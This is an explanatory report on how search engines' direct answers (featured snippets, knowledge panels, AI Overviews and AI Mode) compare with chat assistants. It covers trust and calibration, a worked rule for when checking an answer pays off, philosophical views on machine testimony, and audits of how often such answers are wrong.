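# What direct answers in search engines show about trust in single-response AI assistants

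## Search features that answer directly, and how trust in them is measured

At its simplest, a search engine's results page is a ranked list of links to web pages. Each unpaid link, called an organic result, has a title and a line or two of description, and the user chooses which ones to open. For about twenty years, search engines have also shown direct answers, which the user can read on the results page without opening a link. A direct answer can be a single fact, such as the height of a building, or several paragraphs written by AI.

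Chat assistants, conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, normally give one written response to each question, often without a list of search results. Search engines had been giving people single answers for years before chat assistants became common, so researchers had years to study how people responded to those answers. How much of that research applies to chat assistants depends partly on how similar the two kinds of answers are.

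### One question, four kinds of answer

Suppose someone types "Does melatonin help with jet lag?" into a search engine. Experimenters have used similar questions to study how people respond to wrong answers. The results page varies with the day, the device and the wording, so the details of this example are only illustrative.

The user may first see a featured snippet, which is a boxed passage copied from one web page and placed above the ordinary results, with a link to that page. Google picks the page by how well its text seems to answer the question. Google explained in 2018 that the name comes from the box showing the description before the link, the reverse of a normal result. For a question about melatonin, the passage might be two or three sentences from a hospital's website, with the hospital's name attached.

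The other search results stay below a featured snippet, so a user who doubts the snippet can scroll down and compare. The page it was taken from is usually among those results. In *Featured Snippets Results in Google Web Search*, Strzelecki and Rutecka (2019) examined 163,412 Polish-language searches that produced a snippet. About 49% of the passages came from the top-ranked page, and nearly all the others came from elsewhere in the first ten results.

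Google's systems may also show no snippet when the available pages look poor, and Google's policy bars snippets that contradict expert consensus on medical questions. The policy applies only to snippets, so a page that breaks it can still appear in the regular search results.

When a search engine answers a yes-or-no question by copying a passage, the answer can depend on how the question is worded. Google acknowledged in 2018 that "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" brought up contradictory snippets because its systems favoured pages that closely matched the wording of the search. In the same way, a traveller who asks whether melatonin helps and one who asks whether it is useless could each get a snippet that confirms what they already believed.

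A knowledge panel is a box that displays facts about a person, place or thing, which Google looks up in a database called the Knowledge Graph. Google uses the same database to give one-line answers to questions such as its own example, the height of the Eiffel Tower. The facts come from hundreds of sources, prominently Wikipedia, and Google works with medical providers to vet the content of its health panels.

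The melatonin question doesn't suit this format well, because whether a treatment works depends on the dose, the timing and the traveller, whereas a tower has one height that a database can store. Any panel would most likely be about melatonin itself, with a short description and some key facts, to the right of the results on a desktop screen or among them on a phone. It has no single author, may link to Wikipedia or an official site, and may well leave the question unanswered. If the database holds nothing closely relevant, no panel appears.

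An AI Overview is a new summary of several web pages. Google's AI writes it and places it on the results page with links. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) explains that the ordinary search systems find relevant pages, and a customised version of Gemini, Google's language model (a program that learns to write from a vast body of text), writes a summary that those pages are supposed to support. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The melatonin user might read a paragraph on whether it works, another on when to take it, and a suggestion to ask a doctor. Many of Google's answers about health and money include a similar suggestion to consult a professional.

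A machine wrote those sentences, not anyone at the cited hospitals, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that many readers may not realise this. The organic results still appear further down, but they are a less complete check than they were for the snippet, because 29.8% of the web domains cited by the overviews in this study did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. To check those sources, the user has to open the overview's own links.

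Google withholds overviews when its systems have low confidence in the answer, on highly sensitive topics, and sometimes on breaking news. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Trending searches don't represent everything people ask, so the rate may be different for a question about melatonin. The 64.7% figure may also be out of date. In May 2026 Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, said that a natural-language question would "reliably" bring up an overview, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Google Search is getting its biggest changes ever* (2026), a repost of a story from The Verge.

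The same user could ask a chat assistant instead. Without a web search, the assistant answers from what its model learned in training, and no sentence has a specific page as its source. With a search, it works much like an AI Overview. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) explains that ChatGPT searches automatically, depending on the question, or when the user clicks the search icon. At launch, a "Sources" button below the response opened a sidebar with the references.

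So the melatonin user reads a few paragraphs that the model wrote for this request, with or without links, and can follow up with the details of an actual flight. The response may be hedged or amount to a refusal, but it is still all the user gets. When Google withholds a snippet or an overview, the user still has a page of links to other people's writing, which a chat assistant normally doesn't provide.

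Google's AI Mode is a chat-style version of search. It runs several related searches at once (for a question about melatonin, perhaps one on dosage and another on flying east), merges the results into one response, and takes follow-up questions. In the early test that Google described in 2025, it generally showed ordinary web results instead when confidence in the AI response was low.

### From answer boxes to chat assistants

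When Google launched Google Q&A in April 2005, Microsoft's MSN Search already had a similar feature that used the Encarta encyclopedia, according to BetaNews' *Google Adds Quick Answers to Search* (2005). In an early example from Neowin, the search "Portugal population" returned 10.5 million and a link to the CIA's Factbook. Only a small percentage of searches produced an answer. Google expanded the feature in May 2010, and the Los Angeles Times tried it on the date of John Lennon's death and the height of the Empire State Building in *Google answers questions with new feature* (2010).

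Answer boxes were varied and common by August 2010. Chilton and Teevan, in *Addressing People's Information Needs Directly in a Web Search Result Page*, studied a week of searches on Microsoft's Bing from that month and counted almost a hundred types, including weather forecasts, flight status, currency conversion and dictionary definitions. Some had no links. The triggers were crude, so "weather boston" brought up the forecast but "what's the weather?" did not. With AI Overviews, a full question is more likely to get an answer than a few keywords.

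Google launched the Knowledge Graph in 2012 and featured snippets in January 2014. Google argued that snippets suited phones and voice search, where a list of ten links works poorly. A smart speaker reads one passage aloud, names the source, and sends the link to an app on the user's phone. Smart speaker users were already in nearly the same position as chat assistant users today, with one answer and no list in view. Early snippets also included some embarrassing errors, such as the claim that Barack Obama was planning a coup.

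ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, at first without web search. Google's AI Overviews followed in May 2024. OpenAI added search to ChatGPT in October 2024, first for paying users, and by February 2025 anyone in a region where ChatGPT was available could use it without signing up. Google began testing AI Mode in March 2025, opened it to all users in the United States in May, and expanded it to more than 40 other countries in October, according to PPC Land.

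The two families have since become less distinct. In 2025, Google described an AI Overview as a different experience from talking to a chatbot. Since May 2026, as Google announced in *A new era for AI Search*, users can type a follow-up question into an overview and continue the conversation in AI Mode.

The audiences are very large, though the companies count them in different ways. In *I/O 2026*, a speech at Google's developer conference, chief executive Pichai (2026) said that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode had over 1 billion. Google's separate chat assistant, the Gemini app, had passed 1 billion monthly users by October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

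OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains why that figure may exceed the number of people. A 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics counted signed-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two devices could count twice. The figure for AI Overviews is a weak sign of demand for a different reason, because overviews appear in ordinary searches whether or not people want them, while people choose to open ChatGPT.

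### Trust, reliance and calibration

None of these figures shows whether people believe what they read, or whether they should. Four terms keep those matters apart.

Trust is a person's stated or felt belief that an answer or a system is accurate. Reliance is acting on an answer or adopting it, whether or not the person claims to trust it. The two often go together, but not always. A traveller may say in a survey that AI answers are untrustworthy and then take melatonin at the hour the overview suggested. Another may trust Google but still read three more pages because the trip is important.

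Overreliance is adopting a wrong answer, so nobody can identify it from behaviour without also knowing whether the answer was right. User calibration is how closely a person's reliance on answers, or confidence in them, matches how often those answers are right. A well-calibrated person relies on good answers but not bad ones.

Trust can be poorly calibrated even when the percentage of answers people accept matches the percentage that are right, for example when both are 80%. The table shows two users who each see the same 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong.

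| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 80 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 0 | 16 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20 | 4 |
| Correct decisions in total | 100 | 68 |

Both users accept 80 answers, the same number that are right. User A accepts only the right ones. User B accepts 80% of the right answers (64 of 80) and 80% of the wrong ones (16 of 20), so B is no more likely to accept an answer when it is true. B would get the same result, on average, by rejecting a random fifth of the answers.

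B would have done better by accepting every answer. B would then have accepted all 20 wrong answers but made 80 correct decisions instead of 68. This comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, which they may not be for medical advice. A third user could do worse than B by accepting all 20 wrong answers and 60 of the right ones, which is also 80 acceptances. Users with the same acceptance rate can therefore adopt none of the errors or all of them, so the rate alone does not measure calibration.

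Statements of confidence can mislead in the same way. Suppose B gives every answer a confidence of 80%, and 80% of its answers are right. B is perfectly calibrated in the narrow sense that forecasters use, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Knowing the average accuracy is of limited use to someone deciding whether to take a pill. They need confidence to be higher when an answer is right than when it is wrong.

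The evidence on direct answers comes from surveys, search logs and experiments. Surveys measure the trust people report, while search logs record clicks, which are at best indirect evidence of reliance. Reliance is hardest to infer from a zero-click search, in which the user opens none of the results. Chilton and Teevan pointed out that a good answer box removes the reason to click, though search companies had long treated the absence of a click as a sign of failure. Bing's time-zone box, they noted, offered nothing to click on. They looked instead at whether people later came back to the same kind of answer. Coming back suggests that people found the box useful, but it doesn't show that the box was right or that anyone would have noticed an error.

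Neither method is enough to measure calibration. Researchers have to know which answers are right, include enough wrong ones, and record what each person did with each answer. That usually means running an experiment in which they choose the answers themselves.

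## When it is reasonable to accept a single answer

Someone who reads a direct answer and opens nothing else saves a few minutes but takes a risk. Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2020) named this trade-off in *The dilemma of the direct answer*. They accept that people seem to like direct answers, but argue that the drawbacks for users and search engine developers are greater than one would expect.

### What the user gives up

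Potthast described the users' side of the dilemma in a talk summarised in *Conversational Search* (2020), a report from a computer science seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. Users gain speed and convenience but risk errors and "a reduced hypothesis space for decision making", meaning they consider fewer possible answers.

A single answer can narrow what people read even when it is right. A traveller who reads that melatonin helps with jet lag may never see the page two results down that explains when to take it. A list of results at least makes it obvious that there are other answers, but Potthast noted that voice assistants usually don't convey this.

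Potthast also remarked that the convenience of direct answers "apparently" outweighs their risks. The popularity of these answers is weak evidence for this, because people notice the time they save on every search but often miss the errors.

### A witness or an instrument?

A thermometer only has to be accurate for people to have reason to believe it, whereas a witness should be honest and know the subject, and can be held to account for a falsehood. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for what people learn from what others tell them, and they disagree about whether a search engine can provide it. Much of this debate is about ranked links, so it needs some adjustment to apply to direct answers.

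In a 2012 article, the philosopher Simpson called a search engine a "surrogate expert". The Institute of Network Cultures summarises the article under the same title, *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012). Someone new to a subject can't tell which sources are worth reading and would once have asked a person who knew. Search engines now do that job, so Simpson proposed to judge them by how well they do it. A good one finds the relevant pages, puts a relevant one near the top, and favours credible sources. It is also objective, meaning that its ranking is a defensible judgement of relevance. If a question has two well-supported sides, a ranking that puts every page for one side above every page for the other is not objective.

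A direct answer is very fast. With only one answer, there is no ranking to judge, so it can be objective only if its text describes both sides.

The best reply to Simpson is that a search engine vouches for very little when it ranks pages. As the Institute of Network Cultures points out, it can testify only that a page is a good informant. Simpson's article concedes much of this. Elgesem's *Search engines and the public use of reason* had earlier made a similar point, describing the search engine's testimony as being about which information is most relevant to the query. On this view, if the top-ranked page contains a false statement, the search engine's only mistake is to have recommended the page. That defence is much weaker when the search engine has written the statement itself.

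Some philosophers defend a more cautious version of the testimony view, based on how people behave. They argue that most users open only a few links near the top, so the ranking largely determines which claims they see. They add that there is no settled convention about whether recommending a page also means endorsing it, and that people who say "Google told me" are treating a recommendation as an assertion. They conclude that search companies should accept the duties of a witness. But users can also see each site's name and a preview of its text, and these may persuade them more than the ranking does. This objection is strongest on familiar topics, where people already know which sites they trust.

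Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, rejects the comparison of search engines to witnesses. People usually type keywords into a search engine, not questions, and witnesses don't normally reply with ranked lists. Habgood-Coote compares search engines to library classification systems. If a shelf labelled "Britain" holds only books about England, it gives a distorted picture of Britain even if every book on it is accurate.

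Neither premise holds for a chat assistant, because people ask it full questions and it replies in sentences without ranking anything. The library comparison still applies, though, because every sentence in a summary can be accurate even if the summary leaves out Scotland. Potthast worried about this same narrowing.

Munton (2022) argues in *Answering machines* that a search engine can be a poor source of knowledge even if it satisfies everyone who uses it. Search engines change which information is easy to find, which shapes the categories in which a whole society thinks. Munton concludes that some standards for judging search engines don't depend on users' goals and are separate from moral and political standards. Such standards would be more useful to a regulator. They are little help to a person with one question, who can't see from a single answer how the search engine has affected everyone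 else's view of the topic.

Freiman (2023) concludes in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* that conversational AI is neither a witness nor an instrument. On the usual view, a witness must intend to tell someone something, be responsible for its truth, and be something people can trust as they trust each other. Freiman argues that software meets none of these conditions. An instrument such as a fuel gauge doesn't have to meet them, but we are justified in believing a gauge because it is physically connected to the tank. A chat assistant produces sentences, and their content needs examining too. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs formed from statements that a nonhuman source makes in ordinary language.

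The condition about intention may be too strict. A passenger can learn from a remark overheard on a train, even though the speaker meant it for someone else. The philosopher Green goes further and counts some machine statements as testimony, because listeners understand them as they would a person's statement and form the same belief. Freiman objects that this blurs the difference between people and machines. The condition about responsibility is harder to dismiss. People can blame a stranger for careless directions, but blaming a chat assistant achieves nothing, and nobody at the company that made it wrote the sentence.

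When deciding whether to accept an answer, a source's record matters more than its category. Freiman discusses an account by the philosopher Sosa, in which people gain more reason to rely on an instrument the more often it proves right. Much the same is true of a witness. But, as Freiman points out, Sosa doesn't explain how people find out that the instrument was right. Someone who has accepted 500 answers without checking any knows only about the errors they happened to discover, such as when a shop turned out to be closed.

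### A rule for checking

A check is worth making if it can be expected to save more than it costs. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, d the chance that checking exposes an error if there is one, L the cost of acting on an error, and c the cost of checking. The rule is to check when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

The expected saving on the left side is the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that the check reveals the error, times the loss the person then avoids.

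Suppose someone asks whether a pharmacy is open on Sunday, and the answer is yes. Answers of this kind are right 91% of the time, a figure chosen for illustration. Checking the pharmacy's website takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors. If a wasted trip would take 60 minutes, the check saves an average of 0.09 × 0.8 × 60, or 4.3 minutes, so it is worth making. If the trip would take only 20 minutes, the average saving is 1.4 minutes, which is less than the check takes. The break-even point is a trip of about 28 minutes.

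The table shows these two cases and three variations.

| Case | p | d | L (minutes) | c (minutes) | Expected saving (minutes) | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant pharmacy | 0.91 | 0.8 | 60 | 2 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Nearby pharmacy | 0.91 | 0.8 | 20 | 2 | 1.4 | No |
| Distant, with poor sources to check | 0.91 | 0.3 | 60 | 2 | 1.6 | No |
| Distant, with a slow connection | 0.91 | 0.8 | 60 | 6 | 4.3 | No |
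| Nearby, but the hours changed recently | 0.60 | 0.8 | 20 | 2 | 6.4 | Yes |

The rule assumes that finding an error avoids the whole loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption in a model of workers who can delegate tasks to AI. A worker who catches an error has to redo the task, which takes time and may fail. If the person in the distant-pharmacy case needed 5 more minutes to find the right opening hours, and succeeded only three times in four, catching the error would save 40 minutes instead of 60. The expected saving would fall to 2.9 minutes, still enough to justify the check.

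### Why not checking can be rational

Over 100 questions like the one about the nearby pharmacy, a person who never checks would act on 9 wrong answers and lose 180 minutes. A person who checks every time would spend 200 minutes checking and lose another 36 to errors that the checks miss, for a total of 236. The person who never checks would overrely nine times but would still have the better policy. A low click rate is therefore not enough to show that people are careless.

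Huang and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming any bias or misjudgement. In their model, workers who are poor at spotting errors rationally check less, and small differences in ability can produce abrupt changes in behaviour. Likewise, under the simple rule, someone considering the distant pharmacy should check every time if their checks expose 38% of errors, but never if they expose 36%.

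The model also separates the worker's losses from the employer's, a distinction that matters outside offices too. L is the cost to the person who decides whether to check. A receptionist who reads out the wrong opening hours may lose nothing while the caller loses an hour, so skipping the check can be rational for the receptionist even though it is bad for the caller.

Sometimes it is best not to act on the answer at all. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which is about AI agents that act on stored information, proves that an imperfect check is useful only over a middle range of stakes. When little is at stake, the agent should act whatever the check shows, but when a great deal is at stake, too much risk remains even if the check finds no problem.

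The pharmacy numbers illustrate the upper limit. Suppose a check exposes 80% of errors and never casts doubt on a right answer. If it finds nothing wrong, the answer still has a 1.9% chance of being wrong. If going without the answer would lose the user 30 minutes, acting on it is unreasonable when an error would do more harm than losing about 26 hours. Few errors on a shopping trip would do that much harm, but an error in a decision about medication easily could.

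### What makes a check weak or expensive

Citations help only if opening them exposes errors. Opening the page behind an AI Overview may reveal that the summary misstated its source, but not that the source was wrong. Opening the page behind a featured snippet reveals even less, because the snippet is copied from the page and the user will find the same sentence there. An independent source is a better check. A second AI answer is also a check, but its value depends on whether the two answers tend to share mistakes.

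Poor citations lower d further. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 13 of 21 participants came across answers in Bing Copilot and Perplexity, two AI services that answer questions from web pages, that listed more sources than they used. Someone who opens one of the unused pages may spend the full 2 minutes and learn nothing about the claim. These products may have changed in the two years since then. If d falls to 0.3, as in the table, a check is no longer worthwhile even for the distant pharmacy. The answer is no safer than before, so someone who sensibly skips the check still loses 5.4 minutes on average.

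Some evidence suggests that ordinary checks don't achieve much. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people using web search and a chat assistant, found no significant correlation between using a verification tactic and answering correctly afterwards. Some of the tactics were subjective judgements that involved no other source, so d may well have been low. But people may also verify more when a question is hard, which would hide a real benefit.

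Checking an answer is also harder or more expensive for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points to unreliable connections, expensive mobile data, paywalls and too few local reference sources. Places with these problems may also be poorly covered in AI training data, which would make the answers less dependable. People there would then have more errors to catch and more difficulty catching them.

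### Why an average can mislead

Using a single value of p assumes that every question carries the same risk. Suppose that 80 of the 100 questions about nearby pharmacies are easy, with one wrong answer among them, and that the other 20 concern pharmacies that have recently changed their hours, with eight wrong answers. Overall accuracy is still 91%. Someone who knew which 20 were risky could spend 40 minutes checking only those and lose another 52 to the remaining errors. The total, 92 minutes, is about half the time lost by never checking. But a user who can't tell which pharmacies have changed their hours, and relies on the average accuracy, would check none of the answers, including the 20 where checking would save time.

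In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) uses a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long to explain the problem. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Someone who can safely cross only spans shorter than 6 metres should not cross, even though the 5-metre average looks safe. The spans represent gaps in what an AI system knows, and a question is more likely to fall into a wide gap than a narrow one.

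A better system makes fewer errors, but the remaining errors are no easier to predict. Similarly, doubling the number of supports would halve every span, but the walker would still spend 80% of the distance on the longer ones. The averages of 5 and 6.8 metres differ because the first counts each gap once, whatever its width. A test that samples questions in proportion to how often people ask them would avoid this discrepancy, but it would still produce a single average, which doesn't show which answers to check.

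*Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) tested nine systems, including search engines, language models and AI-written overviews, on yes-or-no questions. All three kinds did better when the correct answer was yes than when it was no, possibly because web pages more often support a claim directly than contradict it explicitly. People who ask such a question don't know the answer, so they can't tell beforehand whether theirs is one that these systems are more likely to get wrong.

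Occasional checks can help people learn where a system is reliable, a benefit the simple rule leaves out. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the work of AI agents, suggests that as errors become rarer, checks matter less for catching them and more for keeping trust calibrated. But people learn slowly this way. At the error and detection rates used here, someone who checks one in 20 of 500 answers, or 25 in total, would expect to find about two mistakes, far too few to show which kinds of question are risky.

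## How often direct answers are wrong

The checking rule depends on p, the chance that an answer is right, and the 91% in the pharmacy example was an assumption. Audits of real direct answers have found anywhere from less than half to 97% of them accurate. Much of that variation comes from which questions the audits used and what the graders counted as an error.

### Featured snippets

Google defended snippets in 2018 by citing 97.4% accuracy in a test the marketing firm Stone Temple had run the year before. Perficient's *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2017* (2017) describes the test, in which testers asked Google Search and four voice assistants 5,000 everyday factual questions. Google Search answered 74.3% of them directly, and 97.4% of those answers were complete and correct. For the other questions, it showed only ordinary results, which didn't count as errors.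 The test also pooled snippets with facts from the Knowledge Graph, so there is no separate accuracy rate for either.

The testers avoided oddball questions, which were the ones snippets were publicly getting wrong. In March 2017 the news site The Outline published a story about false answer boxes. Fortune (2017) argued that Google was implicitly endorsing fake articles, and reported that Google said only that it was "always working to improve our algorithms". A year later Google called the criticism deserved. One snippet had read "women are evil", and Google explained that its systems had given too little weight to pages' authority for rare and fringe searches.

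Errors in health snippets were less spectacular. For KASU's *Seeking Online Medical Advice?* (2017), a public radio reporter asked Google whether pregnant women can eat eggs. The snippet, from a site called Mom Junction, stated that salmonella poisoning would not harm the baby. An obstetrician told the reporter that such an infection can cause a miscarriage. Google had accurately copied the page's error, and the site changed "will not" to "unlikely" after the reporter contacted it. A Google spokesperson could not say how many snippets might be incorrect.

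Academic studies of snippets have mostly been small or have measured something other than errors. *Dr. Google Will See You Now* (Scull, 2020) examined the sources behind the snippets and knowledge panels for the ten most common health searches of 2018. Their quality varied, even within a single source. This doesn't give an error rate, because a weak source can still be right about a particular fact.

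Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Google question-answering quality*, scored Google's answer boxes using criteria they developed themselves. Answers about people scored significantly higher than answers about things, events or organisations. Questions that began with "where" did better than those with "who", "what" or "how", and specific questions did better than vague ones. These comparisons don't show how likely a particular answer is to be wrong, but they can help people decide what to check, because the type of question is visible before the answer appears.

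Pharmacists gave the harshest grades. Nguyen (2021), in *The accuracy and completeness of drug information in Google snippet blocks*, searched for six questions about each of ten common drugs in December 2019. Two pharmacists compared 46 snippets with the official medication guides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website. On a scale from 1 (less than 25% accurate) to 5 (fully accurate), the snippets averaged 2.40 for accuracy and 1.87 for completeness. Snippets on how to take a drug scored the minimum of 1.00 on both.

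Nguyen explains that many of these snippets were too general, which lowered their accuracy scores as well as their completeness scores. The scores therefore don't show that most of what the snippets stated was false. A short passage can hardly match a full medication guide, but a patient who reads only vague instructions for a new drug could still take it wrongly. When a question produced no snippet, Nguyen reworded it until one appeared, where possible, so the sample may include answers that Google had initially held back.

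### A true statement that misleads

Lurie and Mulligan (2021), in *Searching for Representation*, studied searches for who represents a given place in the US Congress, a question with a definite answer. They asked 150 people to look up their own representative and used the resulting search terms as templates. In May 2020 they ran each of 1,803 searches about places in California twice and examined the top result each time.

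They counted a result as "likely to mislead" if it named only one representative from the state, and that representative was either the wrong one or one of several for the area. They didn't count job advertisements or lists of names because they assumed users would keep looking. Lurie did all the labelling.

By this measure, 16% of the featured snippets were misleading in the first round and 17% in the second, compared with 7% of ordinary links in the top position. The comparison is imperfect because Google decides which searches get a snippet, and those may be the harder ones. The overall rate of 12% may also be too low, because people in the initial survey who saw a list of representatives often just picked the first name, Nancy Pelosi's.

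Los Angeles County shows how the errors arose. It had 18 congressional districts, but searches for its representative often produced a snippet about Jimmy Gomez alone. Gomez did represent part of the county, so the snippet's source was accurate. Wikipedia supplied most of the snippets, and Lurie and Mulligan found no Wikipedia article that named the wrong representative. But some articles gave incomplete lists of an area's representatives, and Google's systems presented text about one district as the answer for a whole city or county.

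San Diego was split among five districts, but the snippet usually came from the Wikipedia article on the 52nd. The cause may have been a sentence near the top of that article that contained "San Diego" seven times, which probably made it look like an excellent match.

### Google's remedies

Google announced two rounds of reforms. In 2018 it described new guidelines for the people it pays to rate search results, with more detailed examples of hoaxes, conspiracy theories and other low-quality pages. The ratings helped its systems recognise searches that tend to return such pages, and it might show no snippet for those searches. Google had also made it easier for users to report bad snippets.

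In 2022 Google began using a language model to check whether snippet "callouts" agreed with other high-quality pages. A callout is a few words in larger type above the passage in some snippets, such as "8 and ⅓ minutes" for the time sunlight takes to reach Earth. Google reported that the check had "meaningfully improved" callouts but gave no error rates from before or after. The check might not have helped in Los Angeles County, because other good sources would have confirmed that Gomez was a representative there.

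The same update dealt with questions that have no answer. A search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln had produced a snippet with the correct date of Lincoln's death. Google trained its systems to detect false premises and reduced the number of snippets on such searches by 40%. It also expanded its use of notices warning users when the results as a whole look poor.

### Knowledge panels

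Nobody appears to have published a general error rate for knowledge panels. Google acknowledges that they are occasionally inaccurate and relies on automatic checks and user reports, but gives no figure.

The closest thing to a measured error rate for direct answers comes from a 2012 study by the marketing firm Conductor, soon after the Knowledge Graph launched. Schwartz reports in *Google's Knowledge Graph Has An Error 20% Of The Time* that Conductor found wrong or outdated information for 20% of 50 people who were trending in searches and 4% of 50 people on the Forbes list of celebrities. The combined rate was therefore 12%, lower than the 20% in the headline.

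Conductor compared each panel with the person's Wikipedia entry and, where they differed, worked out when Wikipedia had changed (Murrell, 2012, *Study Purports to Show Google Knowledge Graph Results Often Outdated*). Many of the mismatched panels were two to four days behind. The method therefore measured how quickly Google picked up edits and would have missed any mistake that Wikipedia shared, so even 12% is not quite an error rate.

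A medical study found more missing information than false information in a Google panel. In *Evaluation of Online Consumer Health Information for Idiopathic Scoliosis* (Heady, Weaver and colleagues, 2018), three physicians scored Google's panel on scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, alongside nine websites. The panel came last, with 15.67 points out of 75 compared with an average of 47.6, and none of the physicians would recommend it to patients. It had no information in nine of the 15 categories. The study covered only one panel, in June 2016, and panels are meant to be short.

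### When two answers on one page disagree

AI Overviews can appear on the same page as featured snippets, so researchers can compare two of Google's answers to the same question. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did this for pregnancy and baby care in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. They ran 1,508 searches in April 2025. Of these, 1,037 were questions from a public collection of Bing searches, and the other 471 came from wording 157 yes-or-no questions in three ways each. For example, they searched whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them, and whether it is unsafe.

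An overview appeared for 84% of the searches and a snippet for 32.5%. Both appeared on 322 pages, and human coders judged whether the two answers were consistent. The answers were inconsistent on about a third of those pages (33% in the paper's abstract, 32.3% in its detailed results). When the coders compared only the highlighted text, which may be all a hurried reader sees, 40.7% were inconsistent.

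Few of these conflicts were direct contradictions. Opposite answers, such as safe and unsafe, appeared on 1.8% of the pages, or about six. One pair gave conflicting advice on feta cheese, which can carry a bacterium that causes miscarriage. Mismatched numbers appeared on 18.7% of the pages. The remaining conflicts, on 11.8% of the pages, included different age limits, warnings of different severity, and answers that missed the point of the question. For questions that began with "when", over half of the pairs had mismatched numbers.

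If the two answers on a page are inconsistent, the page is a poor guide for a parent, but the inconsistency doesn't show which answer, if either, is wrong. Suppose an overview says baby acne lasts a few weeks and the snippet says a few months. Either could be right, both could be wrong, or each could describe a different group of babies. Two answers that agree could also share an error, especially if they draw on the same website. The 33% is therefore not an error rate, and the actual error rate could be higher or lower. The figure also covers only pages that had both answers. To find the error rate, researchers would have to compare each answer with medical evidence, as Nguyen's pharmacists did for drugs.

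Two coders also looked for medical safeguards, meaning any suggestion to consult a health professional, and found them in 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets. Hu and colleagues consider these rates worryingly low but acknowledge that no standard exists for which questions need such advice. A question about taking a medicine while pregnant does, but one about when babies start to smile probably doesn't. The percentages would be more informative if the researchers had first sorted the questions by risk.

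The snippets on whether reptiles make good or bad pets had closely followed the wording of the question, but the result for overviews was more reassuring. For the 118 questions where all three wordings produced an overview, the researchers found no significant link between the slant of the question and the slant of the answer. The p-value was 0.08, though, so the study can't rule out a modest effect.

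### The test for The New York Times

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test how often Google's AI Overviews are right. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, The Star's 2026 reprint of the Times article, describes the test. Oumi twice ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test AI models. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2 for the hardest questions, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

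Some of the errors occurred even though Google had found the right page. When Oumi searched for the year Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview reported no record of his induction, although it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him. Another overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened. One of its three sources was a Wikipedia page that contained both years.

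Google replied that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people actually search for. The second objection is strong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed, so they are harder than average. Everyday searches might have a lower error rate. On the other hand, many everyday questions about health or money lack the single short, settled answer that SimpleQA questions have.

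The grading can also be wrong, because Oumi used its own AI model to mark thousands of answers that people could not check efficiently. When errors are rare, even a good grader can distort the result. If a grader misjudged 3% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones, it would report 91% when the true figure was about 94%, so the error rate would appear to be 9% instead of about 6%. The improvement from October to February is more reliable, as long as Oumi graded both rounds in the same way. With this many questions, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than a percentage point or two.

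The article claims that Google produces tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and if 9% of those gave wrong answers, there would be about 51 million an hour. But this assumes that every search produces an overview. If only 13.7% do, the rate Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, the figure falls to about 7 million. Both estimates also assume that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

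A test that checks one fact per question can also miss errors elsewhere in an overview. The overviews that Xu and colleagues studied contained about 13 factual claims each, and 2,609 of the 98,098 claims conflicted with a page that the overview cited. Oumi also checked sources and found that many of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them.

The Decoder also raises the question of whether people would have done any better with the ordinary results, which the test left open. An error rate of 9% is bad if the links below would have led most users to the right answer, but not if users would have been wrong more often without the overview.

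### A later test, with fresh news and false premises

More recently, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children and families, tested AI Overviews and AI Mode for its report *Google Search* (2026). The tests ran from 19 May to 1 July 2026, on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. On questions with known answers, such as who holds an office or a sports record, AI Overviews were accurate 85% to 90% of the time and AI Mode 90% to 100%.

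That is close to Oumi's result, although the questions were different. Both features did worse on news from the previous few days, with only about 75% of responses fully accurate. The errors were usually in the details rather than the general context. During a disease outbreak, for example, both named the correct disease but gave the wrong numbers of cases and hospitalisations.

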